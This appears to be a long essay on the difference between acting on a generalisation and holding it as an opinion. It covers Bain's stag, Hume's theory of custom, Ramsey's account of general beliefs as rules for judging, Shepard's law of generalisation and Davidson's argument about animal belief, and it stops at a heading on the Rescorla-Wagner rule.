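# Practical and theoretical generalisation, and failure as a check on belief

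## The difference between acting on a generalisation and holding one as an opinion

To generalise is to extend what one has found in some cases to new ones. Animals do it when they return to the kind of place where they once found food. People do it too, and they also put their generalisations into words and argue over them. Many generalisations are false. According to an old idea, failure corrects them, because whoever acts on a false generalisation will sooner or later not get what they wanted. This idea applies less widely than it seems to, because people hold a great many generalisations that they never act on.

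Alexander Bain, a Scottish philosopher and psychologist, illustrated the difference with a stag in the second edition of *The Emotions and the Will* (1865). A thirsty stag sees the glistening surface of a brook. The glitter itself relieves nothing, but the stag has come to link it with relief from thirst, so it runs as hard as if the water already touched its lips. Once it has drunk, it stops thinking of the link until it is thirsty again. Bain then imagined a contemplative stag that lies beside a lake when it isn't thirsty and recalls the times it drank there. That stag would be looking at a sequence in nature "as pure knowledge". Bain was not sure that any animal does this. He thought it safer to credit the stag with choosing a lair near a pool, which takes a lasting memory of what pools are good for but still serves a future thirst.

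A *practical generalisation* is a general link held as a readiness to act in pursuit of some end. The thirsty stag holds the link between glitter and water in this way, and so does the stag choosing its lair, since a bad choice would leave it thirsty later. A *theoretical generalisation* is a general claim that someone holds as an opinion, apart from any action of theirs that would fail if the claim were false. The contemplative stag comes close to having one, but it has only memories of one lake. It would also have to hold the opinion that glistening surfaces in general relieve thirst. People form such opinions easily, and Bain attributed this to language, which lets them separate a sequence from the occasions when they need it and treat it as a proposition. Authors draw this contrast in various words, and the two terms used here are labels for it.

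One person may act on a generalisation that another holds only as an opinion. A hiker short of water and someone reading at home may both think that a green patch in a desert valley marks water near the surface, but only the hiker will go thirsty if that is wrong. The reader may repeat the claim at dinner, which is also an action, but its aim is to be interesting or to win an argument, and the reader can achieve that whether or not the water is there. A practical generalisation need not be sensible. Bain counted incantations, auguries and sacrificial rites as cases of belief as strong as any, because people who trust in them act on them.

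### Belief as readiness to act

Bain's stag belongs to his theory of belief, which ties belief to the will. Earlier philosophers, above all David Hume, had taken a belief to be an especially vivid idea in consciousness. Bain argued that an animal needs no belief to drink water already touching its lips, because the relief itself keeps it drinking. Running to the brook brings no relief, so something else has to sustain the running until the animal reaches the water, and this is what we call belief. Engel (2005), in *Belief as a Disposition to Act*, reports that the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce got the idea from a member of his discussion club, who kept urging Bain's definition of belief as "that upon which a man is prepared to act". Peirce came to think that pragmatism, which explains an idea by its conceivable practical effects, was scarcely more than a corollary of this definition.

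Being prepared to act is a standing condition, as solubility is for salt that sits dry in a jar. A stag that has drunk its fill is still ready to run to the next brook when thirst returns, even though it is not thinking of brooks. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the modern version of this idea, which is that believing a claim typically disposes one to act as if it were true.

As a definition of all belief, this faces two standard objections, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) sets out. One is that no belief leads to any particular action by itself. Someone who expects rain will take an umbrella only if they also think that umbrellas keep rain off and would rather stay dry. In an example Engel borrows from Gilbert Ryle, a person who believes the ice on a lake is thin may keep off it, warn children, or advise an enemy to walk across. The other objection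 is that liars and actors behave as if things they do not believe were true. Peirce helps answer this by describing a belief as a habit of acting in ways that bring the desired results only if the proposition is true. A liar's plan can work when the proposition is false, so by that standard the liar does not believe it.

The other objection concerns beliefs of almost no practical relevance. The encyclopedia's example is an American homebody who believes that there is at least one church in Nice. Very little that this person will ever do depends on that belief. Most philosophers who still favour a dispositional view have responded by also counting private reactions, such as feeling surprise or silently drawing a conclusion. Whether or not this rescues the theory, the contrast between practical and theoretical generalisation requires only that some generalisations are readinesses to act. The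 homebody is a problem only for the view that all beliefs are readinesses to act.

Others have drawn the distinction slightly differently. In an 1898 lecture that Engel quotes, Peirce distinguished full belief from opinion by the stakes. He called full belief a willingness to act on a proposition in vital crises, and opinion a willingness to act on it in relatively insignificant affairs. He added that the propositions accepted in pure science are opinions at most. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett instead tied opinion to language. *If you want my opinion* (2007), a blog post that takes up his usage, describes an opinion as a reflective personal commitment to the truth of a sentence, often one that a person forms because others expect them to have a view. Animals get on well enough without opinions. In *Two Contrasts*, Dennett (1991) points out that much of what people expect of the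 world never takes the form of propositions. For example, anyone can anticipate how a liquid will behave when poured, but few could say how they do it.

The most recent version of the distinction contrasts what people endorse with how they live. Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, describes Kennedy, who sincerely says that money does not matter much above a certain basic income, but whose choices and emotional reactions suggest otherwise. On an "intellectualist" view, she believes what she says. On the "pragmatic" view, which Schwitzgebel prefers, she is somewhere between believing it and not believing it, because really believing something requires living accordingly. Schwitzgebel grants that the facts do not force us to accept either description, but defends the pragmatic one as more useful. On both views, Kennedy seems to have two contrary generalisations about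 money, one that she states and one that she acts on. If her way of living disappoints her, the disappointment bears on the generalisation she acts on and can leave the stated one unchanged.

An opinion in Dennett's sense can also be practical. Someone who decides in words which road leads home, and then takes it, holds such an opinion and has a practical stake in whether it is true. A generalisation is theoretical only when nothing its holder does would fail if it were false.

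### Failure, surprise and contradiction

A *practical failure* is an action that does not reach the end it was done for. If the stag runs to a glistening surface to drink and finds a crust of salt, its run has failed, whatever the stag feels or notices. The failure does not by itself show that the generalisation the stag acted on was false. The run would also fail if the surface were a brook and wolves drove the stag away before it could drink.

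Failure and surprise are easy to confuse because they often occur together, but either can occur without the other. Schwitzgebel's blog post *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022) discusses the belief that there is beer in the fridge, and lists going to the fridge when one wants a beer and feeling surprise at finding none as separate dispositions of the person who believes it. Someone who opens the fridge for milk and notices that the beer is gone is surprised but has not failed at anything, since they wanted milk. Anglers, on the other hand, fail at most casts without being surprised.

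The distinction matters because someone who holds a generalisation only as an opinion can still be surprised. A person who believes that all swans are white, but has never acted on that opinion, will be startled by a black one, though no plan of theirs will have gone wrong. By definition, a theoretical generalisation cannot lead its holder into practical failure. Surprise may well correct some beliefs too. In another passage that Engel quotes, Peirce wrote that a habit of belief is perfectly satisfied with itself until it meets some surprise that begins its dissolution. But people can often be surprised and carry on as before without harm. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, in the chapter *On Induction*, mentions people on their first trip abroad who are so surprised to find their own language not understood that they cannot believe it. They can keep up the disbelief for some time,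 but they will have trouble when they try to order dinner.

Contradiction by other people can also unsettle an opinion, even one that no action would ever have affected. In a manuscript of 1873, Peirce described what happens when one community comes into contact with another that thinks differently. People see that their own opinions were an accident of circumstances, that the strangers' opinions came about in the same way and are as good as theirs, and "belief gets all unsettled". But this can happen to true opinions as well as false ones, because people disagree with both.

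Penalties that people attach to opinions have the same defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a Muscovite who believes in 1937 that Stalin's purges are morally wrong and keeps quiet about it. This person could have been killed for speaking up, whether or not the opinion was mistaken. The salt crust, by contrast, leaves the stag thirsty because there is no water there.

### What corrects, and what would guarantee

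Even if failure counts against a generalisation, repeated success does not prove it. Russell (1912) gave the best-known illustration of this in *The Problems of Philosophy*. Domestic animals expect food when they see the person who usually feeds them, and a chicken does so until the day that person wrings its neck. Russell remarks that the bird could have used "more refined views as to the uniformity of nature". People are in no better position about the sunrise, which they expect because it has always happened. They may appeal to the laws of motion, but the only reason to trust that those laws will hold tomorrow is that they have held until now. The fact that the future has always resembled the past is evidence about past futures, and the question concerns future ones. Any argument from experience to cases not yet met assumes the principle it is meant to support. This is the problem of induction,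 which philosophers usually trace to Hume. Russell thought that experience could not refute the principle either, because the principle makes the next case only probable. Someone who has seen only white swans may have judged the probabilities correctly on that evidence even though some swans are black.

Learning from failure still relies on induction. A stag that avoids the salt flat tomorrow because it found no water there today is assuming that the flat will stay as it was. But failure is worth studying because a single case can refute a generalisation that no number of successes could prove. One run to the salt flat shows that not every glistening surface is water, however many good brooks the stag has found. We may therefore be able to say what corrects a mistaken generalisation even if nothing guarantees the ones that have held so far. Failure can also come too late to correct anything,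 as it did for the chicken, which died when its generalisation failed.

The idea that practice corrects people better than study does is much older than Bain. In *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes explains why he gave up letters as a young man and went to see courts and armies. He expected to find more truth in each person's reasoning about matters important to him than in a man of letters' reasoning in his study about speculations that have no effect. In Donald Cress's translation, the outcome of a practical matter "ought to cost him dearly later on if he has judged badly". Ian Johnston's translation, in which events "could punish him soon afterwards", is closer to the French on timing (*bientôt après*). The timing matters because a bad result that comes years later is hard to trace to the judgement behind it. The scholar, like the stag, has an end in view, but he can reach it without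 being right. Descartes noticed that the further a speculation lies from common sense, the more ingenuity it takes to make it plausible, and the prouder the scholar can be of having done so.

The *Discourse* gives a mixed report, though, of what practice taught Descartes. He found about as much diversity among the customs of different peoples as he had found among the opinions of philosophers, and hardly anything in them to be confident about. If living by customs reliably eliminated the mistaken ones, we would expect more agreement, at least among customs that addressed the same problem. He did learn not to believe too firmly anything supported only by example and custom. He then resolved to study within himself, and thought he did this much better than if he had never left his country or his books.

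Descartes's remark leaves open how failure corrects a generalisation. A thirsty stag that finds no water on a salt flat still has to learn the right thing from its failure. Bain based his explanation of this on how readily a creature trusts its first experience. The remark also leaves open which false generalisations failure does not correct, either because people act on them and get by or because they never act on them. Bain held that even knowledge nobody applies involves some tacit appeal to action. If he was right, the second group is smaller than it looks.

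The last question is whether any of this holds for machines. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that the classic literature counted thermostats and chess computers as believers only on a strongly dispositional view of belief, or in a borrowed sense. It adds that large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text, have challenged that assumption. Whether these models have beliefs may depend partly on how we define belief. It is easier to answer whether such a system has goals that its actions can fail to achieve, and whether failure changes what it does next.

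## How animals and people generalise in practice

An animal that has drunk at three brooks and runs to a fourth is relying on more than it has experienced, and so is someone who has eaten bread all their life and bites into a new loaf. The Scottish philosopher David Hume denied that either of them uses an argument that things like this have turned out well before, that nature is regular, and that this one will therefore turn out well too.

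### Custom in place of argument

Hume, in *Of the reason of animals*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), proposed as a test for theories of the mind that where people and animals do the same thing, one explanation should cover both. He thought that philosophers' theories commonly failed this test because they required a subtlety of thought beyond animals, children and even ordinary adults. His own theory was that repeatedly meeting two things together gives us a habit, which he called custom, of expecting the second when we meet the first, with no reasoning in between. A dog that hears anger in its master's voice expects a beating. If beatings follow one signal for some time and later follow a different one, the dog's expectations change to fit its most recent experience.

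Descartes denied that animals reason at all. He argued, according to Mattey's *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, that they cannot express thoughts in speech, and that they perform special tasks well but cannot solve problems in general. Hume set aside special skills such as a bird's nest-building, which owe little to practice, and focused on the ordinary things that animals learn to do.

Hume returned to the subject in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), again under the title *Of the Reason of Animals*. A horse learns what height it can jump and will not try a greater one. An old greyhound leaves the tiring part of the chase to younger dogs and waits where the hare will double back. Neither animal can have relied on an argument that nature is regular, because even philosophers struggle to find a good one, if one exists. Children, most adults, and philosophers in their daily lives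 do not rely on such an argument either. Hume concluded that learning from experience is "a species of instinct or mechanical power".

The step from animals to people is the weakest part of Hume's argument. A person might reach by reasoning what a dog reaches by habit, just as one pupil works out a sum that another remembers. Hume relied on analogy, which by his own account has less force the less alike the two cases are. He admitted that people reason far better than animals, and in a note to the *Enquiry* he tried to explain this while still holding that such reasoning rests on custom. He wrote that some people can follow a longer chain of consequences than others, or are better at separating the circumstance that produces an effect from those that merely accompany it, and that books and conversation add other people's experience to one's own. He also mentioned differences in forming general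 maxims, a delicate task in which he thought haste and narrowness of mind very often lead to mistakes.

By the 1920s psychologists were producing such habits in the laboratory, and Russell (1927), in *Philosophy*, used their work to restate Hume's view. Animals run towards food, and if the farmer regularly appears just before the food does, they come to run towards the farmer. He has then become a sign of food, meaning that the sight of him produces behaviour that only food produced before. A child who avoids a knob after getting an electric shock from it has made an induction from a single case, even if the child is too young to talk. An older child may add that the knob hurts. Russell regarded this sentence as a late development of the habit, and he thought logicians had invented their theories of induction afterwards to show that what people were already doing was sensible.

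Russell did not think the habit of generalising was reliable. One of his examples was an infant in an experiment by the psychologist John B. Watson. The infant had twice heard a loud noise on seeing a rat, and from then on expected the noise whenever he saw it. Russell also mentioned Edmund Burke, who concluded from Cromwell alone that revolutions lead to military tyrannies, and the people of Siena, who thought the Black Death was a punishment for starting too large a cathedral. He thought these generalisations had the same origin. But the infant acts on his generalisation when the rat appears, while Burke could hold his without ever having to act on it. If Russell was right, practical and theoretical generalisations may arise in the same way and differ only in how far failure can check them afterwards.

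### Knowing when to expect an exception

In *New Essays on Human Understanding*, the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz described animals much as Hume later would, but drew a different conclusion about people. He wrote the book around 1704 as a commentary on John Locke, but it was not published until 1765, so Hume had not seen it when he wrote his sections. In the preface, Leibniz compares animals to "empirics", people who go by what has worked before without asking why it worked. Both expect what has happened once to happen again in any case that looks similar, without being able to tell whether the same causes are present. Leibniz thought this was why animals are so easy to trap and why empirics so easily make mistakes. Later in the book, he calls this kind of expectation a "shadow of reason".

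Leibniz's example is the alternation of day and night. The Greeks, the Romans and every other people they knew of had always seen day turn into night and back within twenty-four hours. Anyone who concluded that this happens everywhere would have been wrong, because it does not happen near the North Pole. Someone who understands why day follows night can work out where it will not, which more observations from Athens would not have shown. Leibniz granted that the future usually resembles the past, but the causes behind a regularity can change, and the wisest people look for those causes so that they know when to allow for exceptions.

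An animal can learn an exception after meeting one, as Hume's dog did when the signal changed. Leibniz thought only people could foresee an exception they had never met. Hume could have answered that astronomers learned how the earth moves from observation, so predicting a polar night also rests on custom, through a longer chain of consequences. That seems right, but a creature that goes only by resemblance still has to meet the exception and fail before it can learn, and if the exception is a trap, it may not survive to do so.

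Leibniz also held that reason alone can establish necessary truths, such as those of geometry, which no number of instances could prove. That claim matters little for practical generalisations, since people need the next loaf of bread to be nourishing but don't need "bread is nourishing" to be a necessary truth.

### A rule for meeting new cases

Custom may explain why people expect the next pinch of arsenic to be poisonous, but it is not obvious what they believe when they believe that all arsenic is poisonous. One answer is that they believe a very long list: this piece is poisonous, that piece is poisonous, and so on for every piece there will ever be. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey at first held a view of this kind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019). He gave it up in his 1929 paper *General Propositions and Causality*.

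The paper appeared in the posthumous collection *Foundations of Mathematics and Other Logical Essays* (1931). Ramsey accepts that some general statements are lists, such as "Everyone in Cambridge voted", which covers a limited number of people in a limited place. He does not count "Arsenic is poisonous" as a list, because it goes beyond anything we could know or want to know. Ramsey compares a basic belief to a map of the neighbourhood by which we steer. We could not take in or steer by a map that went on for ever, and "our journey is over before we need its remoter parts".

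Ramsey proposed that a general belief consists of saying or thinking the general sentence and having a habit of forming a belief about each particular case as it turns up. Someone who believes that arsenic is poisonous has no opinion about a lump of it in a mine they will never hear of. But if they are handed a white powder and take it for arsenic, they will believe that this powder is poisonous, and since they want to live, they will not eat it. Ramsey therefore called such generalisations rules for judging, of the form "if I meet an F, I shall regard it as a G".

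This fits practical generalisation well because it shows how a general belief leads to action. The rule produces a belief about the case at hand, which combines with something the person wants to produce the action. It also fits animals, which can have the habit without being able to state the generalisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Ramsey counted the beliefs of animals without language as dispositions to act, and gave the example of a chicken that avoids a kind of caterpillar. Someone who holds a theoretical generalisation can always state it, but may lack the habit.

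On Ramsey's view a rule is neither true nor false, which makes it hard to see how anyone could be wrong to adopt one. He discusses a man who refuses a cake because he thinks, mistakenly in our view, that it will make him ill. Afterwards we and the man agree on all the facts: he did not eat the cake, and he was not ill. We disagree about what would have happened if he had eaten it, and Ramsey says this is because we apply different rules to cakes of that sort. When someone does eat such a cake, one of us may do better with our rule than the other. *Popperians Bayesians and Ramseyians*, an online essay, describes how a rule can then fall out of use. A person whose rule is that swans are white believes that the next swan will be white, and the belief turns out false when the swan is black. After enough such cases the person stops trusting the rule and replaces it, although no one has shown the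 rule itself to be false.

Teichmann (2014), in *Ryle on hypotheticals*, thinks Ramsey's wording, "I shall regard it as a G", is too personal because it describes a habit of the speaker. Teichmann suggests "one should regard it as a G" instead, which explains how we can tell other people that they have the wrong rule. The new wording suits animals less well, since a dog may have a habit but can hardly have a view about what one should do.

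Ramsey tested his account on a harder case, in which everyone has always believed, for no reason, that strawberries cause stomach-ache, and so has never eaten them. Each person believes "if I eat strawberries, I shall have a pain". Ramsey read this as "either I shall not eat them or I shall have a pain", which is true of anyone who never eats them. These people still seem to have got something wrong about strawberries, but Ramsey denied that they had missed any fact. He said that it is a consequence of our rule about strawberries that they would have been perfectly well, and that what was wrong with them was that they did not experiment, though they could hardly be expected to when they thought they already knew the result. To explain why our rule is still better than theirs, he appealed to Peirce's idea that long enough investigation would bring everyone to the same system. On this account,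 a rule that nobody acts against can still be bad, and what makes it bad is what would happen if people investigated.

Unknown laws are another difficulty for Ramsey's account. In his day biologists could say that people's characteristics depend in some way on their chromosomes, but not in what way. Nobody had the habit that the law would describe, so the statement that there is such a law cannot express one. Ramsey answered that the statement means there are facts that would lead us to adopt a rule if we knew them, and that the rule would not then mislead us within the range of our possible experience. This is much more complicated than "if I meet an F", and it reintroduces facts that hold whether or not anyone has the habit. His account also has trouble with "if all arsenic is poisonous, this wallpaper is dangerous", which someone can accept without having adopted any rule about arsenic.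 Ramsey thought that people who seem to reason about whether a law is true are really comparing what they would expect with the rule and without it. That may explain the wallpaper sentence, but it is less clear that it would work for every argument in which a general claim is only one part.

### How far a habit extends

A rule that begins "if I meet an F" does not determine what the creature will treat as an F. Hume suggested that an inference from one case to another weakens as the cases become less alike. He wrote that once we have found that blood circulates in a frog or a fish, we have a strong presumption that it circulates in all animals, but not the certainty we have that the next piece of iron will be heavy. In 1987 the American psychologist Roger Shepard proposed an exact form for this weakening and called it a universal law of generalisation.

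One of his examples is a bird that has eaten an earthworm and now sees another that looks slightly different. Shepard imagined the things a creature can perceive as points in a space, with similar things close together. If the distance between the two worms is d, the strength of the bird's tendency to treat the new worm like the old one is roughly

g(d) = exp(−kd)

where k says how quickly the tendency falls off. With k = 1, a worm at distance 0, which the bird perceives as exactly like the first, gets the full response of 1. A worm at distance 1 gets 0.37 and a worm at distance 2 gets 0.14. Each further unit of distance multiplies the response by 0.37, so most of the loss comes early.

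The law is not true by construction, even though researchers work out the distances from how much creatures generalise. Shepard's method assumed only that generalisation decreases as distance grows. The decrease could have followed a straight line, or stayed level and then dropped sharply, but in data from people and animals it was close to exponential.

Shepard explained the curve by the bird's uncertainty about which things are good to eat. These things occupy some region of the space, which he called a consequential region. The first worm was inside it, but the bird does not know how far the region extends. Suppose the region is s units wide along a single dimension, such as colour, and the first worm is equally likely to be anywhere in it. The chance that the region also covers a second worm, d units away, is then 1 − d/s, or zero if d is greater than s. Since the bird does not know s,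 it has to average this chance over the possible widths.

A small example shows why the result is a curve. Suppose widths of 1, 2 and 4 are equally likely. The chance that a second worm at distance 1 is inside the region is 0, 1/2 or 3/4, depending on the width, and the average is 0.42. At distance 2 the chances are 0, 0 and 1/2, which average 0.17, and at distance 3 the average is 0.08. The chance falls steeply at first and then more slowly, because only the widest region reaches the distant worms. If the widths vary continuously, and the probability of a width s is proportional to s·exp(−ks), the average is exactly exp(−kd) at distance d. Shepard found that other plausible assumptions about the widths gave nearly the same curve. He thought evolution had built the result into birds, not that they do this calculation themselves.

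Later work has supported the curve better than the explanation. In 2000 Ken Cheng trained honeybees to find sugar water in a container at one location, then measured how they responded to copies of the container elsewhere. In both series of tests, exponential functions fitted the decline in the bees' response with distance. Cheng stressed that the law applies only when the animal can tell the two cases apart, as when a bee sees that a location is different but tries it anyway. If the bee confuses the two locations, it has made an error of perception rather than generalised.

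In 1988 Daniel Ennis objected that experiments by Robert Nosofsky contained several exceptions to Shepard's law. Shepard replied that those experiments concerned the exact positions of individual stimuli, while his law concerned the region of things that share a consequence. The distinction is fair, but it narrows a law he had called universal. In 2018 Chris Sims derived the same law from the idea that perception makes efficient use of a limited capacity, and Steven Frank argued that it arises simply because no other form stays the same when the scale of perception is shifted or stretched. If they are right, a creature could follow the law without doing anything equivalent to estimating the edge of a region.

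The curve also does not specify what a given creature finds similar. Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi pointed out that a photograph and its negative are very far apart if compared point by point, but very close if swapping black and white counts as a single simple change. Even so, Shepard's work describes generalisation better than a rule with a sharp edge does. The bird is very ready to eat worms like the one it ate and less ready to eat others, rather than holding that all worms are food. It goes wrong wherever that readiness extends to things that are not good to eat.

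### Davidson's objection to animal belief

All these accounts treat animals as expecting or believing things. The American philosopher Donald Davidson denied that an animal without language can believe anything. Butterfill (2001), in *Awareness of Belief*, quotes him as holding that one cannot believe something without knowing "that one may be wrong". On this view, a dog that runs to the wrong room has no beliefs unless it understands what being wrong is.

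Davidson gave the best-known version of the argument in *Rational Animals* (1982). He argued that a creature with beliefs must be capable of surprise. Someone who thinks there is a coin in their pocket, for example, will be surprised to find the pocket empty. In Davidson's view, such surprise involves noticing a contrast between what one believed and what turned out to be so, which merely being startled does not. This requires a concept of belief as something that can be true or false, which includes the concept of error. He concluded that a creature without the concept of error cannot have beliefs. Davidson then argued that creatures acquire this concept by communicating with others about a world they share, and he could not see how an animal without language would acquire it.

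The premise about surprise is the one to question. A dog that has learned to run to the dining room at the sound of a gong may one day find no food there. It may stop, search the room, and run less eagerly next time. We can describe this without saying that the dog has compared its earlier belief with the facts. A defender of Davidson can agree, but reply that we then have no reason yet to say that the dog had a belief. So the premise supports the conclusion only if we already think that a creature must understand that its expectation could be wrong before that expectation counts as a belief.

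Russell (1926), in *Theory of Knowledge*, thought that we do not require this even of people. Suppose you visit a friend's house and find that he has moved away. You would say you thought he still lived there, though you had probably not considered the question and had only followed your usual route. Your behaviour was mistaken in the same way as if you had explicitly believed he was still there. Russell concluded that belief can be a feature of behaviour, and that an animal which treats its reflection as another animal believes that another animal is there. A defender of Davidson may answer that the visitor at least has the concept of error, and applies it when a stranger opens the door. This is true, but it concerns what the visitor can do after the mistake, and the walk was already mistaken when the visitor set out.

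In his 1927 book, Russell noted that children act as if they know that the bell means dinner long before they can say so, and he saw no good reason to deny that they know it. A rat learning a maze gradually drops the movements that do not lead to food, and it knows the way when it takes the shortest route. On this account, what a creature knows depends on what it is trying to do. Russell once met a man on a bus in Whitehall who did not recognise the Foreign Office but knew it was in Downing Street. The man knew where it was for the purpose of sending a letter, but not for walking there.

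Russell's approach, like Bain's, faces the difficulty that no belief leads to any particular action by itself. When an action fails, we can therefore conclude only that at least one of the beliefs behind it was false. Russell thought we would have to vary the circumstances to separate these beliefs, and that this would be very difficult with animals that cannot speak. Davidson used a similar difficulty as an objection. He asked whether a dog that chases a cat and then barks up an oak believes that the cat went up the oak, the oldest tree in sight, or the tree that the last cat climbed.

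Experiments can answer part of this. If the cat climbs a young pine instead and the dog barks at the tree just as readily, the tree's age and kind made no difference. Cheng's tests on bees similarly showed how far a learned response extended when the location changed. Such tests show which cases an animal treats alike. They may never identify one sentence that states what the animal believes, but a creature without sentences may not have a belief as exact as any of ours.

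Another reply draws on Butterfill's example of someone who can use a map to find their way, and can tell a correct map from an incorrect one, but has no idea why maps work. Butterfill uses this to argue that we can keep track of other people's beliefs without fully understanding what it is for a belief to be true. The example seems to apply to a creature's own expectations too. An animal could act on them, and stop relying on one that no longer got it food, without any notion that an expectation can be false.

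Hume's test also counts against Davidson, because very young children do not seem to understand false belief either, yet they look for toys and reach for bottles much as older children do. Davidson accepted that his view did not credit infants with thought in the full sense. Whether this refutes him depends on how sure we are that a one-year-old looking for a toy believes something about where it is. Most people are fairly sure, and Davidson's argument does not give them enough reason to change their minds.

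If Davidson is nevertheless right, the dog that runs at the sound of the gong believes nothing. It still has a practical generalisation, because it has learned a response in some cases and extends it to new ones in order to eat. This takes more than a mechanism that reacts to things. Russell pointed out that a chocolate machine would never begin to give chocolate for a lit match alone, even if you lit one in front of it every day for a year as you put in your penny. The dog's run can also fail, for instance if a child is playing with the gong. But we could not say that the dog was mistaken. We would have to put its habit into words ourselves, as "the gong means food", and call that false.

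If Davidson is wrong, the dog believes that there is food in the dining room, and its belief is false. The dog learns, runs and goes hungry in the same way whether or not Davidson is right, so its practical generalisation does not depend on its having beliefs. The concept of error allows a creature to test its generalisations. Someone who knows that they may be wrong can look for exceptions before relying on a rule, or eat one strawberry to see what happens. A dog without that concept can still change its habit, but only after the habit has failed.

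## How failure corrects a generalisation

In *The Emotions and the Will*, Bain argued that animals and people trust a first success almost completely, and that the main thing they learn from experience is where to stop trusting. On this view, a dog that runs to the dining room at the sound of a gong and finds food there trusts the gong almost completely after the first meal. Later meals add little to that trust, and the dog learns its limits when it finds the room empty.

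### Confidence after one success

Bain began with the restlessness of animals. A hungry animal has to move somehow, so it follows the first lead it finds. If a road brings it to food, it will take that road again with all its energy, without waiting for a second trial. Bain compared this to Newton's first law of motion, since a creature keeps acting as it began until it meets failure or contradiction, just as a moving body keeps going until a force acts on it. He called this tendency to trust a first experience *primitive credulity*.

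He gave another example in a note for the 1869 edition of James Mill's *Analysis of the Phenomena of the Human Mind*. An animal born on a summer morning, and able to walk at once, would not expect darkness. It would behave as if daylight never ended, until a few days' experience corrected it.

Bain accepted that repetition strengthens confidence, but he denied that five repetitions give five times the assurance of one. He held that "the inborn energy of the brain gives faith, and experience scepticism". A single uncontradicted success is enough for an animal to rely on. Later trials matter largely because the expectation could fail in any of them. Some expectations do fail, and the contrast strengthens confidence in those that survive.

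On this view, minds normally generalise too far. Someone who has always lived in the tropics supposes that water is liquid everywhere. Infants suppose that other minds are just like their own, and give up the belief only after repeatedly finding it wrong. Minds overgeneralise about harm as well as benefit, so a creature that has suffered once in some situation expects to suffer there always. Bain thought that sound belief has to displace these earlier assumptions, and he compared the process to conquering a country that an enemy already holds.

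Bain's account is not entirely consistent. A few pages before he introduced primitive credulity, he wrote that an animal's trust in the look of water grows by stages, and that a young animal heads for distant water with less energy than an older one. We can reconcile the two passages if one success gives a creature a great deal of confidence but not all it will ever have. Two other remarks are harder to reconcile. Bain wrote that a single breach of expectation will undo what a long series of repetitions has established. He also wrote that first impressions can become too strong for any amount of contradiction to overturn. His only hint about how both can be true is that contrary experiences prevent a belief from hardening if they come early.

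Bain admitted that failure does not correct everything. We stop believing first impressions if they are soon contradicted by "realities from which we cannot escape". Others, he wrote, are "less open to correction" and remain part of what we believe to the end. He did not explain in general what separates the two groups.

### Contradiction and doubt

The American philosopher and psychologist William James reached a similar view in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), without starting from action. He imagined a newborn mind whose only experience is the image of a lit candle against a dark background. The candle is imaginary, but the mind cannot suspect this because it knows of nothing else to compare the candle with. James concluded that the mind would have to believe in the candle, and that we believe anything we think of so long as nothing contradicts it. He found the same thought in Spinoza,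 who described a boy imagining a winged horse and nothing else. If James merely dreams of such a horse, it conflicts with nothing else he believes, but saying that his old mare Maggie has grown wings in her stall conflicts with what he knows about her.

Bain and James agreed that belief comes first and disbelief later. Bain thought disbelief came chiefly from an obstacle that stops a creature in what it is doing, while James thought it came from a conflicting thought about the same thing. Such a thought can occur without any action, so James's account also covers opinions that nobody acts on. But a conflict between two thoughts shows only that they cannot both be right, and James held that we then choose which to keep. He thought most people side with their senses. He also noticed that people sort what they think about into separate "worlds", such as science, myth and everyday life, and tend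 to forget the others while attending to one, so they may never compare two beliefs that contradict each other.

In Peirce's *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), failure corrects a belief by producing doubt, which makes us look for something better to believe. For Peirce, a belief is a habit of acting, so doubt is an uneasy state in which we lack such a habit and struggle to acquire one. He called this struggle inquiry. It requires real doubt, and merely putting a proposition in the form of a question does not start it. Poggiani, in *Critical Reflection and Common-Sense Beliefs*, takes Peirce to mean that inquiry should begin from doubts that can disrupt our settled practical inclinations. A failure can produce such a doubt when it interrupts a habit.

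But inquiry need not end in a true belief. Peirce held that we are satisfied as soon as we have a firm belief, whether it is true or false. A stag that has found salt where it expected water might settle on trusting only the glistening surfaces near hills, and be wrong again. Like Bain, Peirce thought that experience mostly reduces our confidence. He believed that people are naturally more hopeful than logic justifies, and that even a lifetime of continual disappointment does not usually cure them of it.

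### Five conditions for correction by failure

A *check* is a process by which the falsity of a generalisation leads its holder to weaken it or give it up. Bain's account requires five things for a practical failure to act as a check, though he never listed them. We can find them by following a false generalisation from when someone relies on it to when they stop.

Failure can correct a generalisation only if its holder acts on it. Bain's creatures run into obstacles because they are already moving. Two people took a green patch in a desert valley for a sign of water, but only the hiker acted on that belief, so only the hiker could learn from thirst that it was wrong.

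Failure can correct a false generalisation only if the action fails because the generalisation is false. Suppose a walker believes that every path in a wood runs due north and, acting on this belief, takes one to reach a station. The path runs north-east but still leads to the station, so the walker catches the train and no failure corrects the belief.

A failure corrects a generalisation only if the person who holds it notices the failure. Suppose a man sends a birthday card to a friend's old address each year, believing that the post office forwards everything. The cards never arrive, but the friend never mentions it, so the man keeps sending them. Strong feeling can also hide a failure. Bain thought that emotion keeps unwelcome facts out of mind, much as a culprit would like to keep witnesses out of court.

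Failure corrects a false generalisation only if the person who holds it blames the right one. A baker whose loaf does not rise was relying on beliefs about the yeast, the oven and the recipe. If the yeast was dead and she blames the oven, she will give up a true belief about the oven and keep a false one about the yeast.

Finally, whoever holds the generalisation has to be able to change it. Russell's chicken could not, because the failure killed it. A creature that survives may still be unable to change if the habit has become too strong, as Bain said of some first impressions. Someone who has moved the kitchen bin may go on for months dropping rubbish where it used to stand, despite knowing what the mistake is.

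Failure corrects a generalisation only if all five things happen, so correction is less likely than any one of them alone. If each had an 80% chance of happening once the previous ones had, a false generalisation would have about a one in three chance of being corrected on a given occasion (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Further occasions help when the obstacle was bad luck, since a baker who blames the oven today may think of the yeast tomorrow. They do not help when the obstacle is permanent, as it is for the reader at home, who never goes looking for water in the desert.

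Meeting all five conditions does not ensure that a better generalisation replaces the old one. The stag might stop running to glistening surfaces altogether and miss the brooks. These conditions also do not apply to every kind of check. The contradictions that James described can correct an opinion even if its holder never acts on it.

### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

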